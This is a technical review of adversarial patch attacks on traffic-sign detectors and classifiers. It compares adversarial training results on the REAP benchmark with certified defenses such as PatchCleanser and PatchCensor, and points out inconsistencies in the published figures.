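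The adversarial version keeps the two-level objective used for classifiers. The inner attack computes a separate patch for each sign and puts it at a random location, so that the detector does not learn to associate patches with one place. The attack, DPatch, raises the detector's whole training loss and so affects boxes and object confidence as well as classes. It runs for only five PGD steps per image because each step takes a lot of computation on street photographs of 1536×2048 pixels. To compensate, the team stored each patch and used it as the starting point in the next epoch (one pass through the training data). A patch can therefore improve over many epochs, although the detector also changes between them.

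The test uses white-box, per-class patches, usually computed in 1,000 steps. The attacker has five photographs per class in the 100-class version and 50 per class in the 11-class version.

### Results on street photographs

The table gives the false negative rate on the 100-class version, averaged over classes. "Trained" means adversarially trained.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | Trained | YOLOF | Trained | DINO | Trained |
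|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 10×10 inches | 15.4% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| 10×20 inches | 22.4% | 6.1% | 42.7% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 50.0% | 13.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 3.6% |

With the smallest patch, adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage. After training, Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of the signs with the patch and 3.1% without it, and YOLOF lost only 1.5 points. But with two large patches, YOLOF still missed 57.7% of the signs after training. Together, those two patches have 37% of the area of a 36-inch stop sign and 72% of the area of the benchmark's square signs, so they probably cause some of the misses just by hiding the sign.

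Hingun and colleagues note that the 11-class version should be easier for the defender, but the attacks did more harm there. The 10×10 inch patch raised the miss rates of the undefended detectors by 23 to 32 points, compared with 11 to 18 on the 100-class version. (The paper's text puts the increase on the 11-class version at 8 to 12 points, which does not match its table.) After adversarial training, Faster R-CNN still missed 59.3% of the signs and YOLOF 69.9% when attacked with two large patches. One likely reason is that the attacker had ten times as many photographs per class. The team limited the number to keep enough signs for testing, and a real attacker could easily take more than five photographs of stop signs.

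Averages over classes also hide large differences between signs. The small ten-inch patch defeated undefended Faster R-CNN on 89.1% of small diamonds but only 6.1% of large ones, because it covers much more of a small sign. Adversarial training reduced the rate for small diamonds to 3.6%. The trained model remained most vulnerable on square signs, where the rate was 15.9%.

### Synthetic signs give a different answer

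Hingun and colleagues also ran the kind of test used in earlier research. They took one clean drawing of a sign per group, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random place in a street photograph. They set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that the miss rates without a patch were about the same in both tests. The table compares attack success rates for the 10×10 inch patch on the 11-class version.

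| Detector | Synthetic signs | Photographed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| YOLOF, trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| DINO, trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training cut the attack success rate against YOLOF by two thirds on photographed signs, but the synthetic results show little benefit. Correcting the synthetic figures by a fixed amount would not help, because the gap varies between sign groups and the groups rank differently in the two sets of results. The synthetic results also depend on arbitrary settings. For many signs, changing only the range of rotation moved the success rate by 20 to 40 points.

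The lighting step explains much of the gap, since a synthetic sign shows the patch at full contrast. But some real signs are also brightly and evenly lit and close to the camera, and an attacker can choose one of these. The REAP averages describe a typical photograph, so a patch on a well-chosen sign may be more dangerous.

### The detector that did better with a patch

The adversarially trained DINO detector missed 9.4% of the signs without a patch but 1.8% with the small one, and its mAP rose from 74.2 to 80.6. Because an attack should not improve detection, Hingun and colleagues looked for two faults that could make a weak defense appear strong. The detector might have memorized the patterns it saw in training, or its gradients might have kept the attacker's search from finding effective patches, a problem known as gradient obfuscation.

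They therefore ran other attacks, per-instance and transfer, against the trained detectors on the 11-class version. The transfer attack used patches computed on another detector or on synthetic signs, which do not depend on the defended model's gradients. The table shows the success rates for the 10×10 inch patch.

| Trained detector | Per-class patch | Per-instance patch | Best transferred patch |
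|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| YOLOF | 17.7% | 28.2% | 13.5% |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The per-instance patch was the strongest for every detector, as expected when the gradients are useful. It reduced DINO's mAP to 63.7, slightly below the 65.7 without a patch, whereas the per-class patch had raised it to 75.1. Adding random color changes or noise while computing the patches made almost no difference. The team tentatively concluded that the detectors really are robust, and attributed DINO's improvement to overfitting to some of the adversarial patches.

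Two details weaken these checks. The per-instance attack ran for 100 steps instead of 1,000, because even that took about a week on one graphics processor, so it may fall short of the upper limit that per-instance patches are meant to provide. The classifier tests by Rao and colleagues showed how much difference a longer attack can make. For Faster R-CNN and DINO, the best transferred patch also beat the per-class patch computed on the defended model. The gaps are small, but a patch optimized directly against the defended model should do at least as well as one transferred from another model.

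The transfer results are particularly weak evidence that adversarial training protects DINO. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks on detectors transfer poorly even to undefended transformer-based detectors such as DINO. They studied image changes other than patches, but the same difficulty may explain why patches made on Faster R-CNN and YOLOF failed against DINO.

The results also depend on the attack used. The 17.7% figure for YOLOF matches the result of RP2, the method Eykholt and colleagues developed for their stop-sign stickers, whereas DPatch succeeded on only 12.7% in the main comparison. Hingun and colleagues used DPatch for training, so a test with DPatch alone favors the defense. Trained Faster R-CNN, however, resisted RP2 better than DPatch.

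In another experiment, the team enlarged the patch to 50×50 inches, larger than any sign. Every normally trained detector failed on more than 99% of the signs, but adversarially trained DINO failed on only 66% in the 11-class version. The researchers suggest that it recognizes signs by their outline, which would be enough to tell many of the 11 classes apart. In the 100-class version, where outlines are less informative, its failure rate rose to 78%.

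The outline cannot be the whole explanation. Octagons and pentagons each have a unique shape among the 11 groups, yet trained DINO failed on 83% of the octagons and 92% of the pentagons. It failed on only 2% of the small diamonds, which it has to distinguish from large ones. The detector may also have learned to treat a patch-like pattern as evidence of a sign, since each patch in training belonged to one. *PBCAT* describes a related risk, in which a detector uses a patch at a fixed position to locate the object's box.

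If adversarially trained DINO does use patches this way, an attacker might make it detect a false sign by sticking a patch on a wall or a lamppost. The REAP tests put patches only on signs, so they don't cover this attack.

### The cost on clean signs

Hingun and colleagues give two different impressions of what adversarial training costs. Their conclusion says that it lowered mAP on clean images by about 5 points. Their table for the 100-class version shows no loss at all:

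| Detector | Clean mAP, normal training | Clean mAP, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| YOLOF | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| DINO | 68.2 | 74.2 |

The 5 points probably refer to the 11-class version. According to the same conclusion, patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs and a defended one on only 1%, which fits DINO's results on that version. For the 11 classes, the paper reports clean mAP only after adversarial training (66.0 for Faster R-CNN, 58.5 for YOLOF and 65.7 for DINO), so readers cannot recompute the difference. Hingun and colleagues reported 67.0 for an undefended Faster R-CNN in the first version of the paper, which had only the 11 classes. That is one point above the adversarially trained one, but it seems to have been a different detector, because its clean miss rate was 16.2% instead of 20.2%.

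Adversarial training does not seem to raise miss rates on clean signs much either. On the 11-class version, it lowered them for Faster R-CNN and DINO and raised YOLOF's from 17.1% to 19.2%. The best-supported estimate is therefore that adversarial training lowers mAP by 0 to 5 points, depending on the detector and the classes.

DINO's 6-point gain on the 100-class version may have arisen because the team trained the normal detectors without data augmentation, the usual practice of varying training images by cropping, recoloring or covering parts of them. Patches vary the images in a similar way, so adversarial training may have provided some of the same benefit. Compared with a normally trained detector that used good augmentation, an adversarially trained one could show a larger loss of accuracy on clean images and a smaller gain in robustness.

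### Is ordinary adversarial training enough?

Hingun and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "may be sufficient to protect against patch attacks in the real world". They also say the result is so surprising that it needs further research before anyone can fully trust it.

The evidence for their conclusion is strongest for one 10×10 inch patch per sign class. In the 100-class test, all three adversarially trained detectors did almost as well against these patches as on clean signs, or better. The defender does not need to know the number or size of the patches, and the method adds no work once the detector is in use.

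For larger patches, the conclusion depends on people noticing and removing them. Removal may shorten an attack, but it doesn't protect cars that pass before then. The stickers in the best-known stop-sign attack were about as large as the two 10×20 inch patches, and trained YOLOF missed more than half of the signs at that size. The headline figures of 28% and 1% are also for the most robust of the three designs. On the same version of the benchmark, the small patch caused trained YOLOF to fail on 12.7% of the signs it could otherwise recognize, or 17.7% with the stronger attack.

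A developer could choose DINO, which did best at every patch size. But nobody has explained why DINO is robust, so it would need testing against a longer per-instance attack and for false signs before a carmaker could rely on it.

### Later work on training detectors

*PBCAT* trains detectors on patches and faint noise at once. It gives each object in a training image a 50% chance of receiving a patch, at a random position near the middle of the object's box. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the loss has the largest gradients. It then adds noise of at most 4 (on the 0–255 scale) to the whole image.

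The method computes the gradients for the attack and for the detector's weights in a single backward pass, so training takes about as long as normal training. Searching for the worst patch position separately for every object, as the classifier studies did for single signs, would be far too slow.

*PBCAT* covers everyday objects and mainly tests the detection of people, so its results do not directly apply to signs. It measures average precision, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. In tests where the attackers knew the defended model, adversarial training raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 37.3% to 77.6% on photographs of people with a computed patch. On clean photographs, average precision fell slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%.

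Training the person detectors on square patches alone gave 35.4%, no better than the undefended detector, and adding noise raised this to 72.8%. In the REAP tests on road signs, training on patches alone had been enough. One of many differences between the two methods is that the patches used to train the person detectors could change a color value by at most 64 out of 255, while the attacks in REAP could use the full range before the lighting step.

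Training on larger patches may not fix the large-patch failures either. In *PBCAT*, doubling the edge length of the training patches lowered average precision against the patch attack from 78.3% to 63.4%. The paper suggests that large patches may destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

Other recent work does not settle the question for road signs. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims worked better than training on any single attack, but their benchmark excludes patches. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches on a stop sign using the camera of a small model car, but their detector had no defense, and they leave adversarial training to future work.

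The measurements by D'Urso and colleagues still help in planning a printed test of an adversarially trained detector. At 30 cm from the camera, large computed patches lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign by between 0.32 and 0.36, from a starting value of 0.78. At 90 cm, no computed patch lowered it by more than 0.02. A plain white square lowered confidence by 0.27 at 30 cm, and at 60 cm a large black square lowered it more than any computed patch did. The patches were computed on a larger version of the detector than the one in the car, which may have made them less effective. A test of an adversarially trained detector would need the same plain squares for comparison, to separate resistance to the computed pattern from the ability to recognize a partly covered sign.

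## How can a defense guarantee that no small patch changes the answer?

Tests of adversarial training measure accuracy only under the attacks that researchers tried. Certified defenses instead use a proof, which relies on the patch being small. If the defender classifies many partial views of a sign, a small patch can affect only some of them. The proof makes no assumption about what the patch contains, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense.

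### Voting over parts of the image

A defense can obtain partial views by showing the classifier one narrow strip of the sign at a time. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, hide everything except a vertical strip b pixels wide, classify what is left and count the result as one vote. They repeat this for every position of the strip, wrapping around at the edge, so a 32×32 image gives 32 votes. The output is the class with the most votes.

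Randomized smoothing, which Wu and colleagues tested on stop signs, samples random noise, so it can only estimate how often the classifier outputs each class. Derandomized smoothing is so named because it needs no random sampling. With 32 strips, the classifier can process every one, so the vote count and the guarantee are exact.

A patch p pixels wide overlaps at most p + b − 1 strips. With a 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel strips, that is 8 of the 32. In the worst case, the attacker controls all eight votes. Each vote that moves from the leading class to a rival shrinks the lead by two, so the answer is safe if

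n_c > n_c′ + 2(p + b − 1) for every other class c′

where n_c is the number of votes for the leading class c. This is the form used by Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. In the example, the lead must exceed 16 votes.

Suppose 25 strips vote "stop" and 7 vote "yield", a lead of 18. If the patch turns eight "stop" votes into "yield" votes, "stop" still wins by 17 to 15, so the reading is safe. With 23 votes to 9, the same attack would give 15 to 17 and change the answer. Perhaps no real pattern could turn all eight votes, but the proof has to assume that one can.

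Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of strips. A 12×12 block contains about as many pixels as a 4-pixel-wide strip (144 versus 128), and a 5×5 patch overlaps a quarter of the possible block or strip positions. Strips still gave better guarantees because the classifier recognized more images from a strip than from a block.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used strip voting to certify 57.6% of images against a 5×5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The first certified patch defense, which computes the range of values each neuron could take under any patch, had certified 30.3% with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. But on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, strip voting reached a clean accuracy of only 44.6%.

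A strip often shows too little to tell similar classes apart. Huang's thesis, *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (2023), examined CIFAR-10 images that strip voting classified correctly but could not certify. The runner-up was often a similar class, such as cat for dog or truck for car. Huang also shrank the pictures from 32 to 20 pixels inside the same frame and retrained the model. The typical lead over the runner-up then fell just below the required 16 votes, and certified accuracy dropped sharply. A loosely cropped road sign is therefore harder to certify than one that fills the frame.

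Strip voting is also slow, since a 224×224 image needs 224 predictions. Salman and colleagues sped it up with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square tiles and processes each as a separate unit, so it can skip tiles that lie entirely outside the strip. They also used only every tenth strip. Their method took 3.2 seconds for 1,024 ImageNet images, compared with 149.5 seconds for strip voting with a standard convolutional network. Clean accuracy rose from 51.5% to 68.3%.

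### Limiting what each feature can depend on

PatchGuard gets its partial views of the image from features inside the network. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a common network, the receptive field is 483×483 pixels, according to *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 certified defenses by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues. That is larger than a 224×224 input image, so a single patch can influence every feature. PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, so a patch can reach only a few neighboring features.

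Each feature then contributes a score for every class, much as each strip contributes a vote, but a score can be any size. If 25 features each give "stop" a score of 3, the total is 75. A patch that reaches four of them could raise the score for "speed limit 80" to 100 at a single position, which would change the model's answer to "speed limit 80".

PatchGuard therefore slides a window as large as the area a patch could corrupt over the map of scores. Huang explains that if the window with the highest score for a class exceeds a threshold, PatchGuard removes it before adding up the rest. An attacker who controls only a few features has to give them extreme scores, which makes them stand out. In the example, PatchGuard removes the window with the score of 100, and "stop" keeps at least 63 points from the 21 features the patch cannot reach. Lower scores would escape removal, but the threshold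 limits how much they can add.

PatchGuard takes only one run of the network, so it is much faster than strip voting. But Salman and colleagues note that it certifies 0% of images against any patch larger than its chosen mask size, whereas strip voting can still certify images against larger patches if the top class leads by more votes.

Small receptive fields also lower accuracy on images without a patch, because no feature can combine evidence from across the image. According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, defenses that restrict the classifier to small regions, including strip voting, reach about 50% to 70% accuracy on ImageNet images without patches, while undefended models exceed 80%.

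### A mask for every patch position

PatchCleanser shows the classifier most of the sign, hiding only one square at a time. It works with any classifier because it changes the image, not the network. The squares form a mask set, and wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask must hide all of it.

The masks do not have to start at every pixel. Along one axis, Xiang and colleagues move a mask in steps of s pixels and place the last one flush with the edge. For a patch of size p, the mask must be at least

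m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. To see why, number the pixels from 0. The first mask hides pixels 0 to m − 1. A patch that sticks out beyond this mask must start at pixel m − p + 1 or later. With the formula above, m − p + 1 equals s, which is exactly where the next mask starts. No patch can therefore slip through between two masks.

For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, six mask positions per axis are enough if each mask is 9 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. Using these positions on both axes gives 6×6 = 36 square masks, the number that Xiang and colleagues use by default. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

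At least one of the 36 masked images is now free of the patch, but the defender does not know which one. A simple majority vote would not help, because the patch may still be visible in the other 35 and make all of them give the same wrong class. PatchCleanser resolves this with a second round of masking:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all 36 predictions agree, output that class (Case I).
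2. If they disagree, find the majority class and every mask that led to a different class. Keep each of these masks in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions for one of these masks agree, output their class (Case II).
3. If no such mask leads to agreement, output the majority class (Case III).

Suppose a stop sign carries a patch that makes the classifier read "speed limit 80". The prediction is still "speed limit 80" with 34 of the masks. One mask hides the whole patch and gives "stop", and another hides part of it and gives "yield". PatchCleanser tests the "yield" mask by adding second masks. One of these hides the patch and changes the prediction to "stop", so the algorithm discards "yield". When it tests the "stop" mask, the patch is already hidden, so every second mask also gives "stop", and the algorithm outputs "stop".

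### Why the patch cannot win

The guarantee holds for every clean image that passes one test, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. Write f(x; A, B) for the classifier's prediction when masks A and B both hide their parts of image x. The test is

f(x; A, B) = y for all masks A and B in the set

where y is the correct class. A and B may be the same mask, so the test includes all one-mask predictions.

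Now let x′ be the same image with a patch, and let H be a mask that hides the whole patch. Once H is in place, x and x′ are identical, so f(x′; H, B) = f(x; H, B) = y for every second mask B. It follows that none of the three cases can return a wrong class:

- **Case I:** The prediction with H alone is y. If all the one-mask predictions agree, they must agree on y.
- **Case II:** Suppose that mask D gives a wrong class in the first round. H is among the second masks, and f(x′; D, H) = y. The predictions for D therefore do not all agree on the wrong class, and the algorithm rejects it.
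- **Case III:** Suppose that the majority class is wrong. Then H is one of the masks that disagree with the majority, and all its two-mask predictions are y. The algorithm would already have returned y in Case II and could not have reached Case III.

PatchCleanser always outputs some class, so it must output y. This proves certified recovery for the image.

An image can fail the test and still be robust to patches. The test also requires the correct class, so developers run it on labeled test images. The resulting certified accuracy estimates how well the defense will work on the road, but it does not guarantee the answer for any particular sign a car encounters.

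### Counting the predictions

With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. Certifying one image takes 666 predictions, one for each pair and one for each single mask.

PatchCleanser usually needs far fewer than the maximum of 666 predictions to read a sign. On most clean images, all 36 first-round predictions agree and it stops there. Each mask that disagrees can add 35 new predictions, so an attacker may be able to delay the answer even without being able to change it.

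Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image with the defense, compared with 17 milliseconds without it, using a vision transformer on one graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine meters in 672 milliseconds. Several graphics cards could process the masked images in parallel to reduce the delay.

The defender can also use fewer masks, but they have to be larger. With four masks instead of 36, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and clean accuracy hardly changed (from 83.8% to 82.7%), but certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. By the formula above, each of the four masks is 128 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so two of them can hide half of it. Training on partly blanked images helps the classifier handle large masks.

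Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant with a much lower maximum number of predictions. It takes two masks that gave different classes, the current candidate and a challenger, and applies both at once. If the new prediction matches the challenger's class, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise, the challenger is eliminated. On an image that passes the two-mask test, the mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, because every pair that includes it gives the correct class. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so the variant needs at most 71 predictions, 36 with single masks and 35 with pairs. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because the variant needs less evidence to accept a minority prediction.

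### Raising an alarm instead

Certified detection drops the second round of masking and raises an alarm if the masked predictions disagree, without working out which one is right. On a clean image that passes the test, every one-mask prediction is correct. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides it still gives the correct class, so either all the predictions are correct or they disagree and trigger the alarm.

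The original version comes from *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), which makes the mask two pixels wider than the patch and moves it one pixel at a time. On a 28×28 image, a 7×7 mask has 22×22 = 484 positions. The mask completely covers a 5×5 patch at nine neighboring positions, which form a 3×3 square in the grid of predictions. The defense checks every such square and records a vote for a class only if all nine predictions agree on it. If more than one class receives votes, the defense raises an alarm.

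Groups of nine make false alarms rarer, since a single misreading of a clean image only causes some abstentions. But abstentions weaken the guarantee, because if the only square that the patch cannot influence abstains, no vote contradicts the attacker's class. McCoyd and colleagues therefore certify an image only if every square votes for the correct class.

Their full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on average confidence, which lets the defender choose between the two risks. On CIFAR-10, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while a low threshold gave 78.8% and 77.6%. False alarms count as errors in clean accuracy.

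PatchCensor, the method in Huang's thesis, applies the same idea to vision transformers. In these networks, each tile draws on information from all the others through a process called attention. PatchCensor hides a block of tiles by blocking attention to it, so it needs no painted square and can use an existing model without retraining. It runs the network once with nothing hidden and once for each possible patch location. If all the predictions agree, it marks the reading as verified.

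On a 224×224 image with 16-pixel tiles, a 32-pixel patch can touch up to three tiles in each direction. Hiding each 3×3 block of the 14×14 grid in turn requires 144 predictions.

The one-mask test is easier to pass than the two-mask test. When Xiang and colleagues ran both kinds of defense with the same masks on ImageNet, certified detection reached 74.3%, compared with about 62% for recovery. But PatchCensor's strict rule makes alarms easy to trigger, because a sticker or a patch of dirt only has to change one masked prediction.

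Huang considers an alarm acceptable when there is a fallback, such as a driver who can take over or a cautious maneuver. Xiang and colleagues object that a fully driverless car has no one to take over. It is also unclear which maneuver is cautious when the sign is unknown. Slowing down is sensible before a possible stop sign but can be dangerous on a highway.

False alarms on clean signs deserve as much attention as alarms forced by an attacker. Under the strict rule, the defense reads a clean image correctly without an alarm only if all the predictions are correct, which is also the condition for certifying the image. If 90% of clean signs meet this condition, the car gets an alarm or a wrong reading on the other 10%. Huang's clean accuracy does not count these alarms because he measures only the model's predictions. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues criticize several other detection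 papers for the same omission.

A sign that gets a "verified" result on the road may still have a patch. If the classifier would misread the clean sign when one particular mask covers part of it, an attacker could place a patch where that mask goes and might get every prediction to agree on the wrong class. Huang therefore describes the guarantee as statistical, meaning that it holds for a known share of images, not for each one.

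### What a certificate assumes

Every certificate depends on a maximum patch size that the defender sets in advance. If the actual patch is larger, the guarantee no longer holds, because the patch can stick out from every mask. Overestimating the size is fairly safe. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchCleanser for four times the actual patch area, clean accuracy barely changed, although certified accuracy fell.

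Whether a mask can hide a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 25 pixels long and one pixel high has the same area as a 5×5 patch, but no 9×9 mask can hide it. The defender can add masks of other shapes. Xiang and colleagues found that six shapes, from long and flat to tall and narrow, cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels in a 224×224 image. Protecting against all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images from 68.2% to 49.8%.

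Most certificates also cover only one patch. To protect against two, PatchCleanser must hide both at once in the first round and add two more masks in the second. With 36 mask positions, this raises the number of combinations to check from 666 to 66,711. Certified accuracy on the same 500 images was 63.2% against a single patch of 2% and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. The best-known stop-sign attack used several separate stickers, so a one-patch certificate would not have covered it unless one mask could hide them all.

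Xiang and colleagues warn in their survey that a patch can look larger in the camera image as a car approaches. This matters mainly for detectors, which process the whole street scene. In an image cropped to the sign, the patch covers roughly the same share at any distance. But a classifier's certificate applies only after cropping, so it does not cover a patch that makes the detector miss the sign or crop it badly.

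Finally, the guarantee requires the model to classify the clean sign correctly, and PatchCleanser requires it to do so with any two masks in place. A certificate does not correct a model that already confuses two speed limits.

### Newer mask sets

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to recover the correct class in a single round of masking. It places the masks so densely that k different masks hide any given patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. The model classifies each masked image once. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask outputs that class, on the assumption that it comes from the k images in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise, it outputs the majority class.

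Lyu and colleagues present this as a large saving, because the work grows in proportion to the number of masks and not to its square. But dense placement needs many more masks. With k = a × b, where a and b are the numbers of overlapping masks along the two axes, their formula for an image L pixels wide is

N = ⌈aL / (m − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (m − p)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They use 48-pixel masks against a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with a = 3 and b = 2. That gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 predictions for every image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666, and its faster variant at most 71.

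The guarantee is also in doubt. The paper's four theorems, proved in the extended version, *CertMask* (2025), concern where the masks go and how many the defender needs. They don't show that the rule for choosing the class is safe, and a simple case suggests that it is unsafe. Suppose the six images without the patch give "stop", one other image also gives "stop", and the remaining 1,169 give "speed limit 80". "Stop" then appears seven times instead of exactly six, so CertMask outputs the majority class, "speed limit 80", which is wrong.

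Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Their figure is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for certified detection, which would be expected if the certification checks only one-mask predictions. Without a proof for the voting rule, the 75.5% figure is not comparable with PatchCleanser's certified recovery.

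*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of PatchCleanser. A car has no way to check whether PatchCleanser's answer for a particular sign is certified, because the two-mask test requires the correct class. The car would have to use the model's unmasked prediction instead. Suppose a clean sign passes the original test, but a patch then changes the unmasked prediction. The patched sign will always fail the car's version of the test, even though PatchCleanser's final answer is right, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct class and the unmasked prediction is wrong.

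MRCert uses up to four masks. If the two-mask predictions disagree with the unmasked one, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same when any two others are added, and outputs that class. If adding any three others also leaves the prediction unchanged, MRCert certifies the answer. The extra masks are necessary because the certificate has to hold for every image that differs from the camera's image by one patch. If the camera's image already contains a patch, some of those images contain two.

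The guarantee still assumes that the real sign carries at most one patch of the stated size. On ImageNet, MRCert could still certify 35.1% of images after an attack with a 16×16 patch, while Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE, an earlier defense, failed completely. The drawback is again the amount of computation, since 36 masks would allow the same 66,711 combinations as protection against two patches.

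## How many traffic signs can be certified, and why so few?

Most certified defenses were designed for photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, and they do worse on road signs. Huang compared four of them on GTSRB against a patch covering 2% of the image, or one seventh of its width. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on the same dataset against a patch covering 2.4%. Certified recovery and certified detection are different guarantees, so their scores can't be ranked together.

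| Guarantee | Defense | Tested by | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Strip voting (derandomized smoothing) | Huang | 2% | 52.7% | 16.0% |
| Recovery | PatchGuard | Huang | 2% | 68.6% | 33.6% |
| Recovery | PatchCleanser, small network, normal training | Saxena and colleagues | 2.4% | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Recovery | PatchCleanser, small network, mask-aware training | Saxena and colleagues | 2.4% | 93.2% | 53.5% |
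| Recovery | PatchCleanser, ResNet-50, normal training | Saxena and colleagues | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Recovery | PatchCleanser, ResNet-50, mask-aware training | Saxena and colleagues | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| Detection | Minority Reports, adapted | Huang | 2% | 96.4% | 54.7% |
| Detection | PatchCensor | Huang | 2% | 99.9% | 83.7% |

Strip voting and PatchGuard are unusable here because they misclassify between a third and a half of the signs even without an attack. A narrow strip through a sign shows a piece of the rim and a sliver of the symbol, and many classes share both.

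On traffic signs, PatchCleanser keeps most of its clean accuracy but certifies almost no images with a normally trained classifier. Although it certified far more images than strip voting did on ImageNet, it certifies fewer on signs unless the developer changes the training.

### Two scores for the same defense

The 83.7% figure for PatchCensor is doubtful. Another table in Huang's thesis gives 97.1% clean and 70.3% certified accuracy for the same patch size, also after training on partly hidden signs. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021), the article on the method, reports both results without explaining the difference.

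A typing error is unlikely, because Minority Reports also scores lower in the other table (48.4% instead of 54.7%). The results for Food-101, a set of food photographs, are identical in both tables. The 83.7% is slightly higher than the 83.1% that the more detailed table gives for a patch a quarter of the size. The sign results in the two tables therefore probably come from different trained models or test images.

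The clean accuracy of 99.9% is a reason to suspect the test images, because none of the eight undefended networks that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on GTSRB exceeded 99.4%. The images may have been split at random into training and test sets, which would put photographs of the same physical signs in both. This is only a guess, but 70.3% is the safer figure to use.

PatchCensor also raised alarms when there was no attack. Out of 100 clean signs, it verified the correct class for about 70 and a wrong class for one, and it raised an alarm for the other 29.

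### The symbol in the middle

Saxena and colleagues traced PatchCleanser's failure to the center of the sign. They took the small network after normal training, hid one 9×9 square of each 32×32 image, and measured the error at each of 36 mask positions. The network misclassified about 3% of the signs when the mask was at the border and 50% to 59% when any of the four masks covered the center.

The central masks hide the digits of a speed limit or the pictogram of a warning sign. Without its digits, a 30 sign looks the same as a 50 or an 80. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test.

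These failures matter a lot because a certificate requires all 666 predictions to be correct, and 138 of them are made with at least one of the four central masks.

Huang explains the low scores on GTSRB differently, arguing that a sign fills most of its image, so a mask is more likely to cover part of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because objects in CIFAR-10 usually fill much of the image too, and PatchCensor certified 92.8% of those images against a 2% patch. On Huang's shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures, PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, so smaller objects were harder to certify.

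The more convincing explanation is that a sign's class often depends on very few pixels. A dog is still recognizable when a mask covers its head, because its legs, fur and outline remain visible. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so a mask that covers the digits hides the speed limit.

### Training with the defense's own masks

Saxena and colleagues respond by training the classifier on the kind of images that PatchCleanser will show it. Their mask-aware training solves

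minimize over θ: E over (x, y) of E over (i, j) ~ π of [ L(f_θ(x · m_i · m_j), y) ]

where m_i and m_j are two of the 36 masks, each a grid with zeros inside the hidden square and ones elsewhere. The loss L is the usual cross-entropy, and π is the rule for choosing the pair:

1. Draw mask j at random from all 36.
2. With probability ½, draw mask i from the 16 masks in the inner 4×4 part of the grid. Otherwise, draw it from all 36.
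3. Hide both squares, and train the network to give the correct class for what remains.

The researchers also vary the brightness of each training image by up to 30%. In their experiments, they trained the network only on masked signs. PatchCleanser stays the same, so its proof still holds for the new classifier.

The sampling rule only modestly increases how often training images include the masks that caused the errors above 50%. Each inner mask is 3.25 times as likely as a border mask to be drawn as i, but only four of the 16 inner masks caused those errors. About 27% of the training images include at least one of those four, compared with 21% if both masks were drawn evenly. Saxena and colleagues did not test a version without the preference for the center, so its contribution is unknown.

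The training as a whole raised certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for ResNet-50, which had been pretrained on ImageNet and received 128×128-pixel images of the signs.

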